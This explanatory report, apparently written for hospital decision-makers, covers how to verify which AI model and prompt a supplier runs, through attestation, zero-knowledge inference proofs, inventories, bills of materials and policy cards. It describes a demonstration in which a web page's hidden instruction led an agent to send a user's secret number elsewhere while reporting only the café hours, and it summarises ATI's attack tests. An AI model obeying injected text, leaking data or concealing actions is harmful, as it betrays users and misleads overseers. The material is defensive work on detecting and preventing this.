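Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that new workloads would run on Google Cloud. The Google servers handle the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use. They combine NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, Intel processors with a TEE called TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple also built its latest models with technology behind Google's Gemini family.

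The phone still accepts only software that Apple has approved. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two engineers at Google, say the platform meets Apple's goals for security and transparency, but Apple said the service would build up to the full set of protections during a preview over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple was still running its own servers alongside Google's and that the companies hadn't disclosed which Google regions were involved. It also reported that an updated security guide was due later in the year.

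After the change, the model family, the chips and the owner of the building behind the hospital's summaries could all differ from last year's, and the phone would accept the new servers under the same kind of rule. Apple's announcement describes where the models come from but gives no version or hash that a reader could match to a published evaluation.

### Who checks what in other systems

Google announced its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models in Google's cloud, and the user's device checks the servers before sending data. Anthropic had published research in June 2025 on confidential inference in trusted virtual machines, where software can decrypt sensitive data only inside a protected environment. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) still lists Anthropic's work among efforts under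 way.

*Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation, September 2026) describes Weight Custody Manifests, which protect a model's owner when a customer runs the confidential model on its own machines. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the serving software that may use them, and both the model's builder and a custodian sign it. The custodian's key service sends the customer's server a fresh challenge and releases the decryption key only if the server's attestation matches the list. The server must keep renewing its permission. If it doesn't, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

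In a demonstration, the key service released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and withheld it when the measurement was changed. The attestations were synthetic and no model was loaded, so this tested only the rule for releasing the key. If the hospital ran a closed model this way, it could read in the manifest which weights and serving software the two parties had approved, which is more than most hosted services disclose.

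Shiina and colleagues' system, CORDE, has the clearest link to the model files. The attested software image contains the expected hashes of the weights, the tokenizer and the configuration. At startup, a loader compares the downloaded files with these hashes before the serving program can open them:

`measurement → software image → expected hashes → model files`

If someone swaps a weight file, the loader rejects it. If someone also edits the list of hashes to match, the measurement changes and users can refuse to connect. So a user who knows the right measurement, and has read the image or trusts an auditor who has, can tell which weights the server was set up to load.

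| System | Who checks | What the check ties together |
|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | The user's device | The server and a release in Apple's log |
| Private AI Compute | The user's device | The server and Google's approved software |
| Anthropic's research design | Whoever controls the decryption keys | Access to data and approved software |
| Weight Custody Manifests | The custodian's key service | Particular weights and approved serving software |
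| CORDE | The user, usually relying on an auditor | The server, its software image and the hashes of the model files |

All five exist mainly to keep data or weights confidential. A user may learn that approved software ran but never see the system prompt or usage policy.

CORDE records the exact content, recipient and stated reason before any user data leaves the protected environment, which a configuration hash can't do. In one demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret reference number, told it not to share the number, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address. The agent sent it and told the user only the opening hours. The weights and software were as approved, so every hash would have matched, but the log showed the number in the outgoing request. Recording these disclosures added 0.44% to the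 average time for 723 test tasks.

### Physical attacks and trust in chip makers

All these systems depend on hardware that keeps its signing keys secret. In 2025, academic researchers placed cheap devices between a server's processor and its memory and defeated the protection of several widely used TEEs. In some cases they extracted the keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker forge attestations. The attacks required physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks.

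That answer is reasonable if the customer trusts whoever runs the data centre, but it is less reassuring for the hospital, whose supplier may own the servers.

In its 2024 design, Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might reach a server. Apple photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each machine, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor further checks at the data centre. Because each request goes to a small set of servers chosen without knowledge of the user, breaking into one server exposes only a small share of requests. Apple (2026) also published a report for which Ernst & Young examined its claims about its controls over setting up PCC servers, from May 2025 to April 2026.

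Users still have to trust Apple's hardware keys. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns those keys. If Apple signed a false attestation for a machine running other software, a phone would have no independent evidence to contradict it.

The Google servers spread this trust among more companies. Converge Digest reported that Apple considers confidential computing insufficient by itself. Apple therefore keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data, it also requires evidence from security hardware from at least two vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone should not be enough to pass off a fake server as genuine. But users now depend on more firmware, supply chains and attestation systems, as Husain and Nguyen point out.

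Few hospital suppliers will have a hardware ledger or two independent sources of attestation. CORDE's security argument, for example, assumes that the TEE hardware works and that its makers do their part correctly, and does not cover attacks that infer secrets from timing. Before relying on a supplier's attestations, the hospital should ask who can physically reach the servers, and whether that includes the supplier's own staff.

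## FlashProve: proving which model produced a response

A cryptographic proof can tie a discharge letter to a particular model even if the hospital trusts neither the chip maker nor the owner of the servers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a research prototype that makes such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters. Secure hardware does a similar job much faster, but the hospital can check a proof on its own computer.

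### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

1. *Commit.* The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. *Run.* The model receives an input and produces an output.
3. *Prove.* The provider computes a proof that the committed weights turn this input into this output.
4. *Verify.* The hospital checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output. It never sees the weights.

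*JSTprove* (2025) lists three properties such proofs need. Completeness means an honest provider can always convince the hospital, and soundness means a dishonest one almost never can. Zero knowledge means the hospital learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

The hospital can check the result without repeating the whole computation because a random test can cover many calculations at once. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of weights by lists of numbers. Take a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the input (5, 6). The correct outputs are 17 and 39:

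`1×5 + 2×6 = 17     3×5 + 4×6 = 39`

A checker picks two random multipliers, say 2 and 3, and combines the rows into one: twice the first plus three times the second is (11, 16). It then compares two totals:

`11×5 + 16×6 = 151     2×17 + 3×39 = 151`

If the provider had claimed 17 and 40, the second total would have been 154. The checker can reuse the combined row for every token, which saves a lot of work when the table has thousands of rows and the text has a thousand tokens. The provider must commit to its outputs before it knows the multipliers, or it could choose errors that cancel out.

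In a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital doesn't have the weights, so the provider supplies the combined values and evidence that they agree with the commitment. It masks anything that would reveal the weights. The provider gets the multipliers by hashing everything it has already committed to, so it can't predict them before committing, and the hospital doesn't have to be online while the provider makes the proof.

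### FlashProve's speed and cost

Anthropic's team worked with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. Maverick is a mixture of experts, which means that each token passes through only some of its weights, about 17 billion of the 400 billion. The prover has to cover only those. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, report these figures:

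| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests; 17 for a single request |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

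A batch of 24 takes almost four minutes, so the hospital would either hold each letter until the proof arrived or file it and check it afterwards. The prover also needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory to hold the weights, which it feeds to the GPU one layer at a time.

The team proved the protocol's three properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly, and nobody has formally verified the prover. A bug in the prover shouldn't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights.

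### Which tokens a proof checks

The figure of 110 tokens per second counts all the text the prover processes, most of it input. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token. According to Solberg (2026), which presents the competing proof system *Sable*, the proof covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens and confirms that the next token is the model's most probable choice. At the batch speed, the prover confirms one token about every nine seconds. Checking a 300-token letter this way would take the provider 300 proofs and about 47 minutes of GPU time.

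An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, but its test is looser than requiring each token to be the model's most probable choice. This policy is more practical for letters, though it gives the provider some freedom over the wording. It could well accept either clinic's name in Camargo's example of hidden steering.

FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, so its strict test suits only a service that uses greedy decoding, which means always picking the most probable token. A reply that someone has cut short also passes, so the hospital would still need a signed receipt for the complete letter.

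Ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic, which creates another difficulty because rounding can vary from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that language model APIs can give different answers to the same request even with greedy decoding. A proof needs one correct result for each input, so FlashProve replaces the model with an integer-only version, built from a third-party release with 4-bit weights.

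This integer version's first choice of word differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of Wikipedia text. If letters had similar rates and the provider served the 16-bit model, between 7 and 9 of every 100 honest one-token checks would fail, and almost no honest letter of 300 tokens would pass the strict test at every position. The rates may be lower for text the model wrote itself, but a provider that wants strict proofs needs to serve the integer version.

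Sable covers more of the reply. Its proofs include the rule for when the model stops, so a shortened letter fails, and they cover random sampling from a seed that depends on a number chosen by the client. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Anyone who collected about 19,000 of them could reconstruct the weights, so a provider couldn't use Sable for a closed model.

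### Where a hidden system prompt fits

The model reads the system prompt before it writes, so the prompt is part of the computation's input. A proof that leaves it out is about a different computation from the one that produced the letter. The provider can deal with this in two ways.

The supplier can show the hospital the whole input. Sable requires the client to receive every token, including any system prompt that the server adds, and the client's software rejects a proof for a text whose beginning is hidden. A supplier with a secret prompt would therefore have to reveal it, though this isn't a problem if the hospital wrote the prompt.

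Alternatively, the provider can commit to the prompt and prove that the model received the committed text. FlashProve's commitment covers only the weights, so the prompt would need its own commitment and the proof would have to cover both. *FlashProve-Next*, an independent researcher's design, puts hidden prompts, tool templates and the sampling rule into the same published identifier as the weights. Its proofs also cover reasoning that the provider hides from the user. The hospital could then confirm, without reading the prompt, that the approved one was in use.

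The prompt also counts toward FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, so the instructions, the patient's notes and the letter would all have to fit into roughly two pages of text. A usage policy written for staff isn't part of the computation, so no proof of inference can cover it.

### Connecting the commitment to an evaluated model

A provider could commit to a small, cheap model on the first day, call it "Llama 4 Maverick", and produce valid proofs for years. The proofs would show that the same weights produced every letter, but someone else has to establish which model those weights belong to.

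If a model's weights are open, anyone can download them and recompute Sable's commitment. Solberg wants a registry, never the server, to publish that commitment when the developer releases the model. FlashProve's commitment includes secret randomness to hide the weights, so downloading Maverick isn't enough to recompute it. The provider would have to open the commitment to an auditor or prove something about its contents.

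Proving a model's test scores would be useful because anyone could then check those reported in its model card. In 2024, researchers demonstrated this for small models. The developer publishes a proof that the committed weights achieved a certain benchmark score, and a user can later ask for a proof that an answer came from the same weights. Multiple-choice tests suit FlashProve because the answer can be a single token. At the published batch speed, proving 500 answers would take about 80 minutes on one H100, as long as each question fits into the window.

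The scores in an existing model card would not automatically apply to the version FlashProve runs. Meta tested its own version of Maverick, not FlashProve's integer version of a 4-bit copy, and FlashProve's developers published no results on task benchmarks. For Sable, Solberg found that the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on a set of school mathematics problems. Differences this small probably wouldn't change a hospital's decision, but its auditor should still test the version in service, as with a compressed model.

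Each proof also uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights, so one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. That is about 16 million requests at 24 per batch, the figure in the table, but fewer than 700,000 at one per batch. After that, the provider has to publish a new commitment to the same weights. Without evidence that only the randomness had changed, the hospital would have to treat the new commitment as a new model.

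*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. An auditor can use such a proof only if the evaluators recorded the commitment with their results.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

TOPLOC avoids the computation needed for a full proof. The server saves a compact hash of some of the model's internal values as it generates a response, which adds almost no work. A checker with the same model recomputes these values and compares them with the hash, allowing for small rounding differences. The checker needs a GPU, but it can process all the tokens in the finished response together, which is faster than generating them one by one.

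According to *FlashProve-Next*, checks of this type work when the checker has the weights, the full text of the prompt and the random seed. An auditor could meet those conditions if a hospital's supplier runs an open-weight model. For a closed model, the provider would have to give the auditor the weights. The result is also statistical, so a very small change to the model might stay within the tolerance.

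*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes another check for open-weight models. (The system shares its name with Meta's model by coincidence.) The server performs the large multiplications and sends all the results to the user's computer, which tests them with random combinations like the one above and does the remaining steps. The user's computer also needs data prepared from the public weights. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a laptop without a separate graphics card received and checked 7 to 15 tokens per second from Llama 4. By comparison, FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token when it handles a single request.

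*FlashProve-Next* aims to support closed models on ordinary floating-point servers. The provider commits to a record of the whole computation and then proves only randomly chosen blocks, with an allowance for rounding. If a fraction σ of the computation is bad, *k* random blocks expose it with probability

`1 − (1 − σ)^k`

The default setting takes 105 samples from each of three groups to detect cases where at least half of the computation is bad. The chance of missing such a case is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵, small enough to defeat a provider that makes an enormous number of attempts. But a provider could replace 49% of the tokens in every letter and stay within the limit. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 691 samples per group and about 6.6 times as much computation for proving. The design is also at an early stage, and one proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

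| Method | What the checker needs | Main cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | A trusted commitment and the input | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | Random sampling, shortened replies, long inputs |
| Sable | A trusted commitment and the full input | 41 to 50 times the computing time | Closed models |
| TOPLOC | Weights, full prompt and seed | A second run of the model by the checker | Small changes; closed models |
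| Maverick (Merbaum and colleagues) | Data prepared from public weights | A fast connection and work on the user's computer | Closed models |
| *FlashProve-Next* | A trusted commitment, the request and the reply | Proofs of a few hundred sampled blocks | Anything below the chosen limit |

### Proving one response in a hundred

A provider could cut the cost by proving a random sample of its responses. If a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as the response, proving 1% of responses adds

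`0.01 × 72 = 72%     to     0.01 × 94 = 94%`

to the provider's GPU time. Even this small sample nearly doubles the bill. Proving one response in a thousand would add 7% to 9%.

Suppose that a proof always fails when another model wrote the response. With a 1% sample, the chance of catching at least one of *m* substituted responses is 1 − 0.99^*m*:

| Substituted responses | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
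|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

If the hospital's assistant writes 200 letters a day and the supplier moves all of them to a cheaper model, the sample has an 87% chance of exposing the change on the first day. If the supplier moves only two letters a day, it would take 150 days to reach a 95% chance of detection. A single altered letter would almost certainly go undetected.

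FlashProve's default test would do worse, because a cheaper model often picks the same next word as the original. If the two models agree 80% of the time, a one-token check exposes only a fifth of the substituted letters in the sample, and the provider would have to substitute about 1,500 letters before the hospital had a 95% chance of catching at least one. The hospital would check 60 of its 6,000 letters a month, and an honest provider serving the 16-bit model might fail four to six of those checks, so a failure wouldn't prove substitution. Checking whole letters with the looser test should separate the models better, since a substitute has hundreds of chances to produce an unlikely word.

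The supplier must not know in advance which letters the hospital will check, or it could use the approved model for those alone. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes random sampling from records that the operator has already committed to. In the hospital's case, the supplier would log a hash of every request and letter, and the hospital would choose the sample afterwards. The contract should count a refusal to provide a proof as a failure.

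It should also cover requests that are too long to prove. Under FlashProve's current limit of 1,024 tokens, a supplier could use the approved model for short notes and a cheaper one for longer notes, and no valid proof could reveal the switch. Patients with the longest notes often have the most complicated medication, so the hospital would need another check for their letters.

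## Company inventories: comparing running systems with approved records

The discharge-letter assistant is probably one of dozens of AI systems in the hospital. Others might book appointments, sort referrals or answer staff questions about pensions. The hospital needs an internal inventory of each system and its approved configuration to notice when a system departs from what the safety committee approved. This inventory is separate from the public registers that some laws require.

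### Red Hat's system cards

Most system cards are PDFs or web pages, so a company can't easily compare them or check them automatically. Red Hat, an open-source software company, has proposed a Hazard-Aware System Card that software can read and combine with others into an inventory (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprints of Trust*).

| Part of the card | Contents |
|---|---|
| System blueprint | Architecture, data flows, model names and versions, intended use |
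| Hazard analysis | Possible harms, how likely each one is, and the guardrails against it |
| Fixes | Security flaws and safety hazards that the current version fixes |
| Optional parts | Serving software, agent design, hosting platform, open-source components |

Each hazard has a number, such as ASH-2025-0142. No central body assigns these numbers, so each company would issue its own. Sidhpurwala and colleagues accept that two companies might use the same number for different hazards, but prefer this to having no numbers.

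The company's build tools fill in most of the card when developers release a new version. They take the model version and test results from the model registry, the hosting details from the deployment files, the guardrail settings from the guardrails' configuration, and the hazards from the issue tracker. Software then checks the card for missing fields, signs it and labels it with the release number. In Red Hat's simpler prototype, a script combines data files from the build with a template to produce a web page.

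Before a release goes live, a "release gate" can read its card and block it if the card lists no security contact, a hazard has no mitigation status, or the guardrails have reverted to an older version. Compliance staff can also combine the cards into an inventory and search it for stale entries or missing references.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate the card with an imaginary health chatbot. Users discover they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developers make a separate safety-check model more sensitive to celebrity names, and add a line to the chatbot's system prompt telling it to defer to a medical professional. Version 1.3 of the card lists the hazard and both changes.

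If a hospital used this chatbot but still listed version 1.2 in its inventory, a hash check would flag the running prompt as unapproved. Restoring the approved prompt would remove part of the safety fix. Whoever investigates the alarm therefore needs the card's change history as well as the two hashes.

The card describes what the build tools put into a release. Its essential parts don't include hashes of the prompt or the weights, and a release gate can't detect later edits to the prompt in a live database. The hospital could store the approved hashes beside each card and compare them with the signed manifests that its systems send at the start of each session.

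Red Hat's catalogue of cards for its own products, last edited in June 2026, has seven, including one for the assistant on its customer website. Companies can also buy inventory software. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) examined ten commercial platforms and found that their registers commonly record a system's name, purpose, owner, model details, data sources and deployment status. Published prices included $799 a month for five uses of AI at VerifyWise and $170,000 a year at Collibra. Hashes aren't among the common fields, so a buyer should ask whether the register can store them.

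### Bills of materials and signed models

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. If researchers find a flaw in a software library, a company can search its lists for every product that uses that library. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI models and datasets too. CycloneDX 1.7 is an international standard, Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025).

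| Information | Where CycloneDX puts it | Where SPDX puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and revision | `purl` and `version` | `name` and `externalIdentifier` |
| Hash | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` |
| Contents of the model card | `modelCard` | Fields such as `limitation` and `typeOfModel` |
| Link to the full card | `externalReferences` | `externalRef` |

A shortened CycloneDX entry for the hospital's letter-writing model, with an invented hash, might look like this:

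```
{ "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "letters-model",
  "modelCard": { "considerations": { "useCases": ["Drafting discharge letters"] } },
  "components": [
    { "type": "data", "name": "weights-1",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b71f20d6" } ] } ] }
```

CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* works through a record for Qwen-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba Cloud. The record identifies the model by its Git commit on Hugging Face. The hospital can use the commit to download the right revision, but hashing a weight file on a server doesn't produce a commit identifier. To check the server's copy, the hospital also needs a hash of each file. SPDX's *AI* profile requires licence information for every AI package, but SPDX makes the hash optional, as the model diagram from the standards body OMG shows. A valid SPDX record can therefore establish whether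 the hospital may use a model without giving it any way to check the files.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what a bill of materials for AI should contain. It includes the model's hash, the hash algorithm, a link to the model card, and the intended area of application, such as healthcare. If the author of the record doesn't have the model file, the hash entry should be "unknown". Many records for closed models will probably say this, because companies that build on these models never receive the weights. The list has no element for the system prompt, so a hospital that followed it exactly would have no prompt hash to compare.

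A bill of materials can contain errors or end up beside the wrong files. Model signing reduces the risk of a mismatch. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format that lists the hash of every file in a model, including the configuration and tokenizer, and covers the whole list with one signature. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the model's files stay unchanged. Often one team trains a model and another deploys it, and the signature lets the deploying team confirm that it has the training team's files. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the signing software, which checks a model against its signature and the signer's claimed identity.

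A valid signature doesn't mean that the hospital should run the model. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a server cluster that refused a model signed with a key it trusted, because the model's signed bill of materials declared a GPL version 3 licence and the site allowed only Apache 2.0 and MIT. Every test run includes one case that the cluster should admit and six that it should refuse, each for a different fault. The cluster relies on the declared licence, so a trusted signer could still get a model admitted by declaring a false one.

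### A register with four systems

Suppose the hospital checks its register on 1 December 2026. The supplier of the letter assistant has restored the approved prompt since the November incident. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| System | Approved prompt | Running prompt | Approved policy | Running policy | Policy valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter assistant | 3f6c18e9 | 3f6c18e9 | 71aa30bf | 71aa30bf | 30 June 2027 |
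| Appointment chatbot | 52d0e8b1 | c94a7f36 | 71aa30bf | 71aa30bf | 30 June 2027 |
| Referral sorter | 0be713ac | 0be713ac | e6285d90 | e6285d90 | 31 October 2026 |
| Transcription tool on one ward | No entry | No report | No entry | No report | No entry |

The letter assistant matches its record. The appointment chatbot has a different prompt, and a hash comparison finds this at once.

The referral sorter passes the same comparison, although its policy expired a month ago. Nobody has edited the policy, so its hash still matches. To catch this, the hospital has to compare the expiry date with today's date, which takes one extra line of code but only works if the record includes the expiry date.

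The transcription tool has no approved hash and sends no manifest, so there is nothing to compare. The first three rows could all be correct while a doctor on the ward records consultations with a service that nobody has reviewed. Combining system cards doesn't help either, since an unregistered tool has no card. Yang and colleagues list detecting such "shadow AI" among the testing functions of commercial platforms, separately from the register.

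The hospital could look for unregistered systems in several places:

- Network logs show connections to the addresses of AI companies, but not the use of a personal phone on a mobile network.
- Purchasing records and card statements show subscriptions, but not free accounts.
- Sign-in logs show which outside services staff open with their hospital account.
- Suppliers' release notes may reveal that software the hospital already uses has gained an AI feature.

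Comparing two of these sources gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose the network logs reveal 30 AI tools, the purchasing records reveal 24, and 18 tools appear in both. The hospital has found 36 different tools. If appearing in one source makes a tool neither more nor less likely to appear in the other, the estimated total is

`30 × 24 / 18 = 40`

so about four tools are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because a free app on a doctor's own phone will escape both searches.

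Once the hospital finds the transcription tool, it can review and register the tool and start collecting its hashes. It should also follow up on any registered system that stops sending manifests, because the system may have been switched off or replaced with a version that doesn't report.

### Refusing to run an altered agent

A periodic check of the register may not find a changed prompt until the system has used it for days. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested software that refuses to run an agent unless it matches its approved build. They simulated eight organisations, each with five agents for student services such as admissions and financial aid, and ran attack tests in two of them.

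Just before an agent's model runs, ATI compares the model, the web-search tool and the SHA-256 hash of the system prompt with their approved records. Any mismatch stops the request. Other parts of ATI check the requester's identity and certificate, apply rules to database access, and keep a signed log.

The researchers ran 14 attacks on agents built with five language models, using five wordings and three repetitions, for up to 75 trials per attack. A panel of language models judged whether each attack had been stopped. The table shows the share stopped as the researchers added defences. The middle column also includes the identity and certificate checks.

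| Attack | No defences | With configuration check | With rules on actions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the web-search tool | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Someone alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| An attacker hides instructions in data | 51% | 52% | 52% |
| One organisation orders changes to another's records | 15% | 16% | 71% |

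Without defences, an attack fails only if the model refuses to go along with it. A replacement model does the agent's normal work and has nothing to refuse, so none of the swaps were stopped. The scores of 100% are less impressive than they look, because the attacks changed exactly the values that ATI compares. The tests mainly confirm that this comparison works and that a model's refusals are a poor substitute for it.

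With every defence on, the average share stopped across all 14 attacks rose from 43% to 84%. The researchers deduced some of the figures behind these averages from how the checks work rather than measuring them. For the 11 attacks that they ran at every stage, the share rose from 40% to 80%. The agents completed 92% of ordinary tasks with ATI and 91% without it. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, while a model call takes a second or more.

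Nguyen and Husain say they don't measure program files, containers (the packages that hold an agent's software) or the host machine, because a simulation in code has no equivalent of these. The checks run in the same process as the agent and only when a request first arrives, so agents that receive part of the work later aren't checked again. ATI identifies the tool by its module and function names, so an attacker who rewrote the function but kept both names would apparently pass the check.

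The researchers have released a separate package for real organisations, but their experiments don't cover it. The organisation that runs an agent can write its approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. Each request then carries a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiving organisation compares that report with the token. A hospital could use this to check a laboratory's agent before giving it access to test results. But the report comes from the laboratory's own machine, so whoever controls that machine could falsify it. Nguyen and Husain suggest adding hardware attestation, which the prototype doesn't have.

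### An approved system doing another job

In the last row of the table, the agent that received the order was running its approved model, tools and prompt, so the configuration check made almost no difference. The improvement came from a rule that prevents one organisation's request from changing another's records.

A configuration deviation is a difference between the approved system and the one that is running. A use deviation occurs when people use an approved system for something outside its approved purpose. Suppose a hospital's personnel department has a chatbot that answers staff questions about pensions and sick pay. A manager pastes in 40 job applications and asks it to rank the candidates. The hashes of the weights, prompt, tools and usage policy are the same as when it answered questions about sick pay. The receipt contains a new request hash, but every request has a new hash,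 so this doesn't reveal the change in use. The register shows a perfect match even though nobody has tested whether the chatbot ranks applicants fairly.

To detect this, the hospital first needs a precise statement of what the chatbot may do. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes writing such statements as JSON files that software can enforce. Each rule names who is acting, the action, what it applies to, the conditions, and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation to a person. The card can also list the evidence that the system must save when it applies a rule. One of Mavračić's examples is an assistant that suggests how urgently patients need care:

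| Action | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a category | Vital signs present, risk below 0.6, confidence at least 0.8, no red flag | Allow |
| Suggest a category | Red flag, confidence below 0.8, missing vital signs, or chest pain at 65 or over | Require escalation |
| Issue a diagnosis | Always | Deny |
| Issue a prescription | Always | Deny |

These rules don't cover every patient. For example, neither applies to a 40-year-old with complete vital signs, no red flag, a confidence score of 0.9 and a risk level of 0.7. The risk is too high for the first rule, and the second doesn't include risk level. Mavračić's validator checks formats, dates and missing fields, but the listed checks don't look for cases that no rule covers. A hospital that adopts the format should add a default rule, and escalation would be the safest default here.

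The validator also wouldn't catch the referral sorter's expired policy. It checks that a card's end date isn't earlier than its start date, which remains true after the card expires. The end date appears to be optional, so the hospital would have to require one and compare it with the current date.

For the benefits chatbot, the hospital might write these rules:

| Who | Action | Applies to | Effect | Evidence to save |
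|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Answer a question | Benefits information | Allow | Topic and source document |
| Personnel adviser | Assess a claim | One employee's benefits | Require escalation | Name of the reviewer |
| Anyone | Compare people | Job applications | Deny | User, department and time |

Before the chatbot is deployed, the hospital stores the card's version and hash in a registry, so a later edit to the rules will show up as a configuration change. Enforcing the rules is harder. If the chatbot had to open the recruitment database to see the applications, software could block that step, but when a manager pastes them into the chat, software has to detect from the text that someone is comparing people, and it will make mistakes. Suppose 20 of 5,000 monthly requests are for ranking applicants, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of ordinary requests. Each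 month, the hospital would get 18 correct alerts and about 50 false ones.

Usage logs can supply context that the text alone lacks:

| Log entry | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| User's role and department | The recruitment team is using a benefits tool |
| Program that sent the request | Someone has connected the chatbot to recruitment software |
| Type of task and data | The request compares people, or contains job applications |
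| Rule applied and outcome | The software denied the request, or no rule covered it |
| Hash of the session manifest | Which configuration gave the answer |
| Destination of the answer | The chatbot's ranking went into an applicant's file |

Mavračić's triage card requires similar entries, including the rule applied, the confidence score and the model version. The system keeps them for a year, and a clinical governance board reviews the assistant's performance every 14 days.

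The hospital has to decide how much of each conversation to keep. ATI's log stores only hashes of what an agent sends to its tools, which protects private data. But an auditor can't later learn from a hash that the text was a job application. Keeping every conversation in full would expose staff questions about illness, pregnancy and debt. A reasonable compromise is to keep a record of the task and data types for a long time, and the text for a few weeks with restricted access.

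Even good logs don't record what people do with the chatbot's answers outside the system. A manager could ask for a neutral summary of each application in a separate session and then rank the summaries by hand. The hospital would have to learn about the ranking from the people involved in hiring.

### Harmless edits

A configuration check flags every edit, including harmless ones. If the hospital has 50 systems and each gets two routine corrections a month, staff will receive 100 alarms a month. After dozens turn out to be spelling corrections, they will probably stop reading the rest carefully.

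Some of these alarms come from comparing the wrong identifier. On Hugging Face, correcting a typo in the model card gives the whole repository a new commit identifier, even though the weights stay the same. CycloneDX's record for Qwen-7B lists the files separately, with different commit identifiers for the repository, the configuration file and the weight files. A hospital that compares the hash of each file can see that only the card changed.

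Updating the register as part of each release prevents many mismatches between running systems and approved records. The company should add the hash of a newly approved prompt to the register before the prompt goes live. If the supplier introduces the prompt gradually, the old and new versions will both be running for a few days, so the register should list both as approved, with an end date for the old one.

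The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Changing "every medicine" to "the main medicines" in the letter assistant's prompt is a small edit that could matter to patients, while a long new paragraph about the hospital's postal address may not. The reviewer therefore has to read the changed text, as with Grok's prompts.

Under Mavračić's design, every change to a policy card creates a new version that needs its own approval. This makes sense for a rule about prescriptions, but sending each spelling correction to the safety committee would waste its time. The hospital could let a named person other than the editor approve corrections that leave the instructions unchanged. Any other change to the prompt would require a new set of test letters before approval.

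## The EU AI Act and US rules: what must be documented, registered and updated

Changing a system prompt can have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of some AI systems to describe the version they sell, record later changes and sometimes repeat their assessment. But its rules on documentation, logs and registration don't require a hash, a version number for the system prompt, or proof that the running system matches the documented one.

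Suppose the hospital's personnel department buys a tool that ranks job applicants. The supplier's system prompt includes "Score each applicant against the advertised criteria." The supplier later adds "Deduct points for unexplained gaps in employment." The model's weights stay the same, but applicants who took time off because of illness or to raise children may now rank lower.

### Which EU duties apply, and when

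The Act's most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, so the hiring tool is high-risk. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Drafting discharge letters isn't listed in Annex III, so the letter assistant would probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device.

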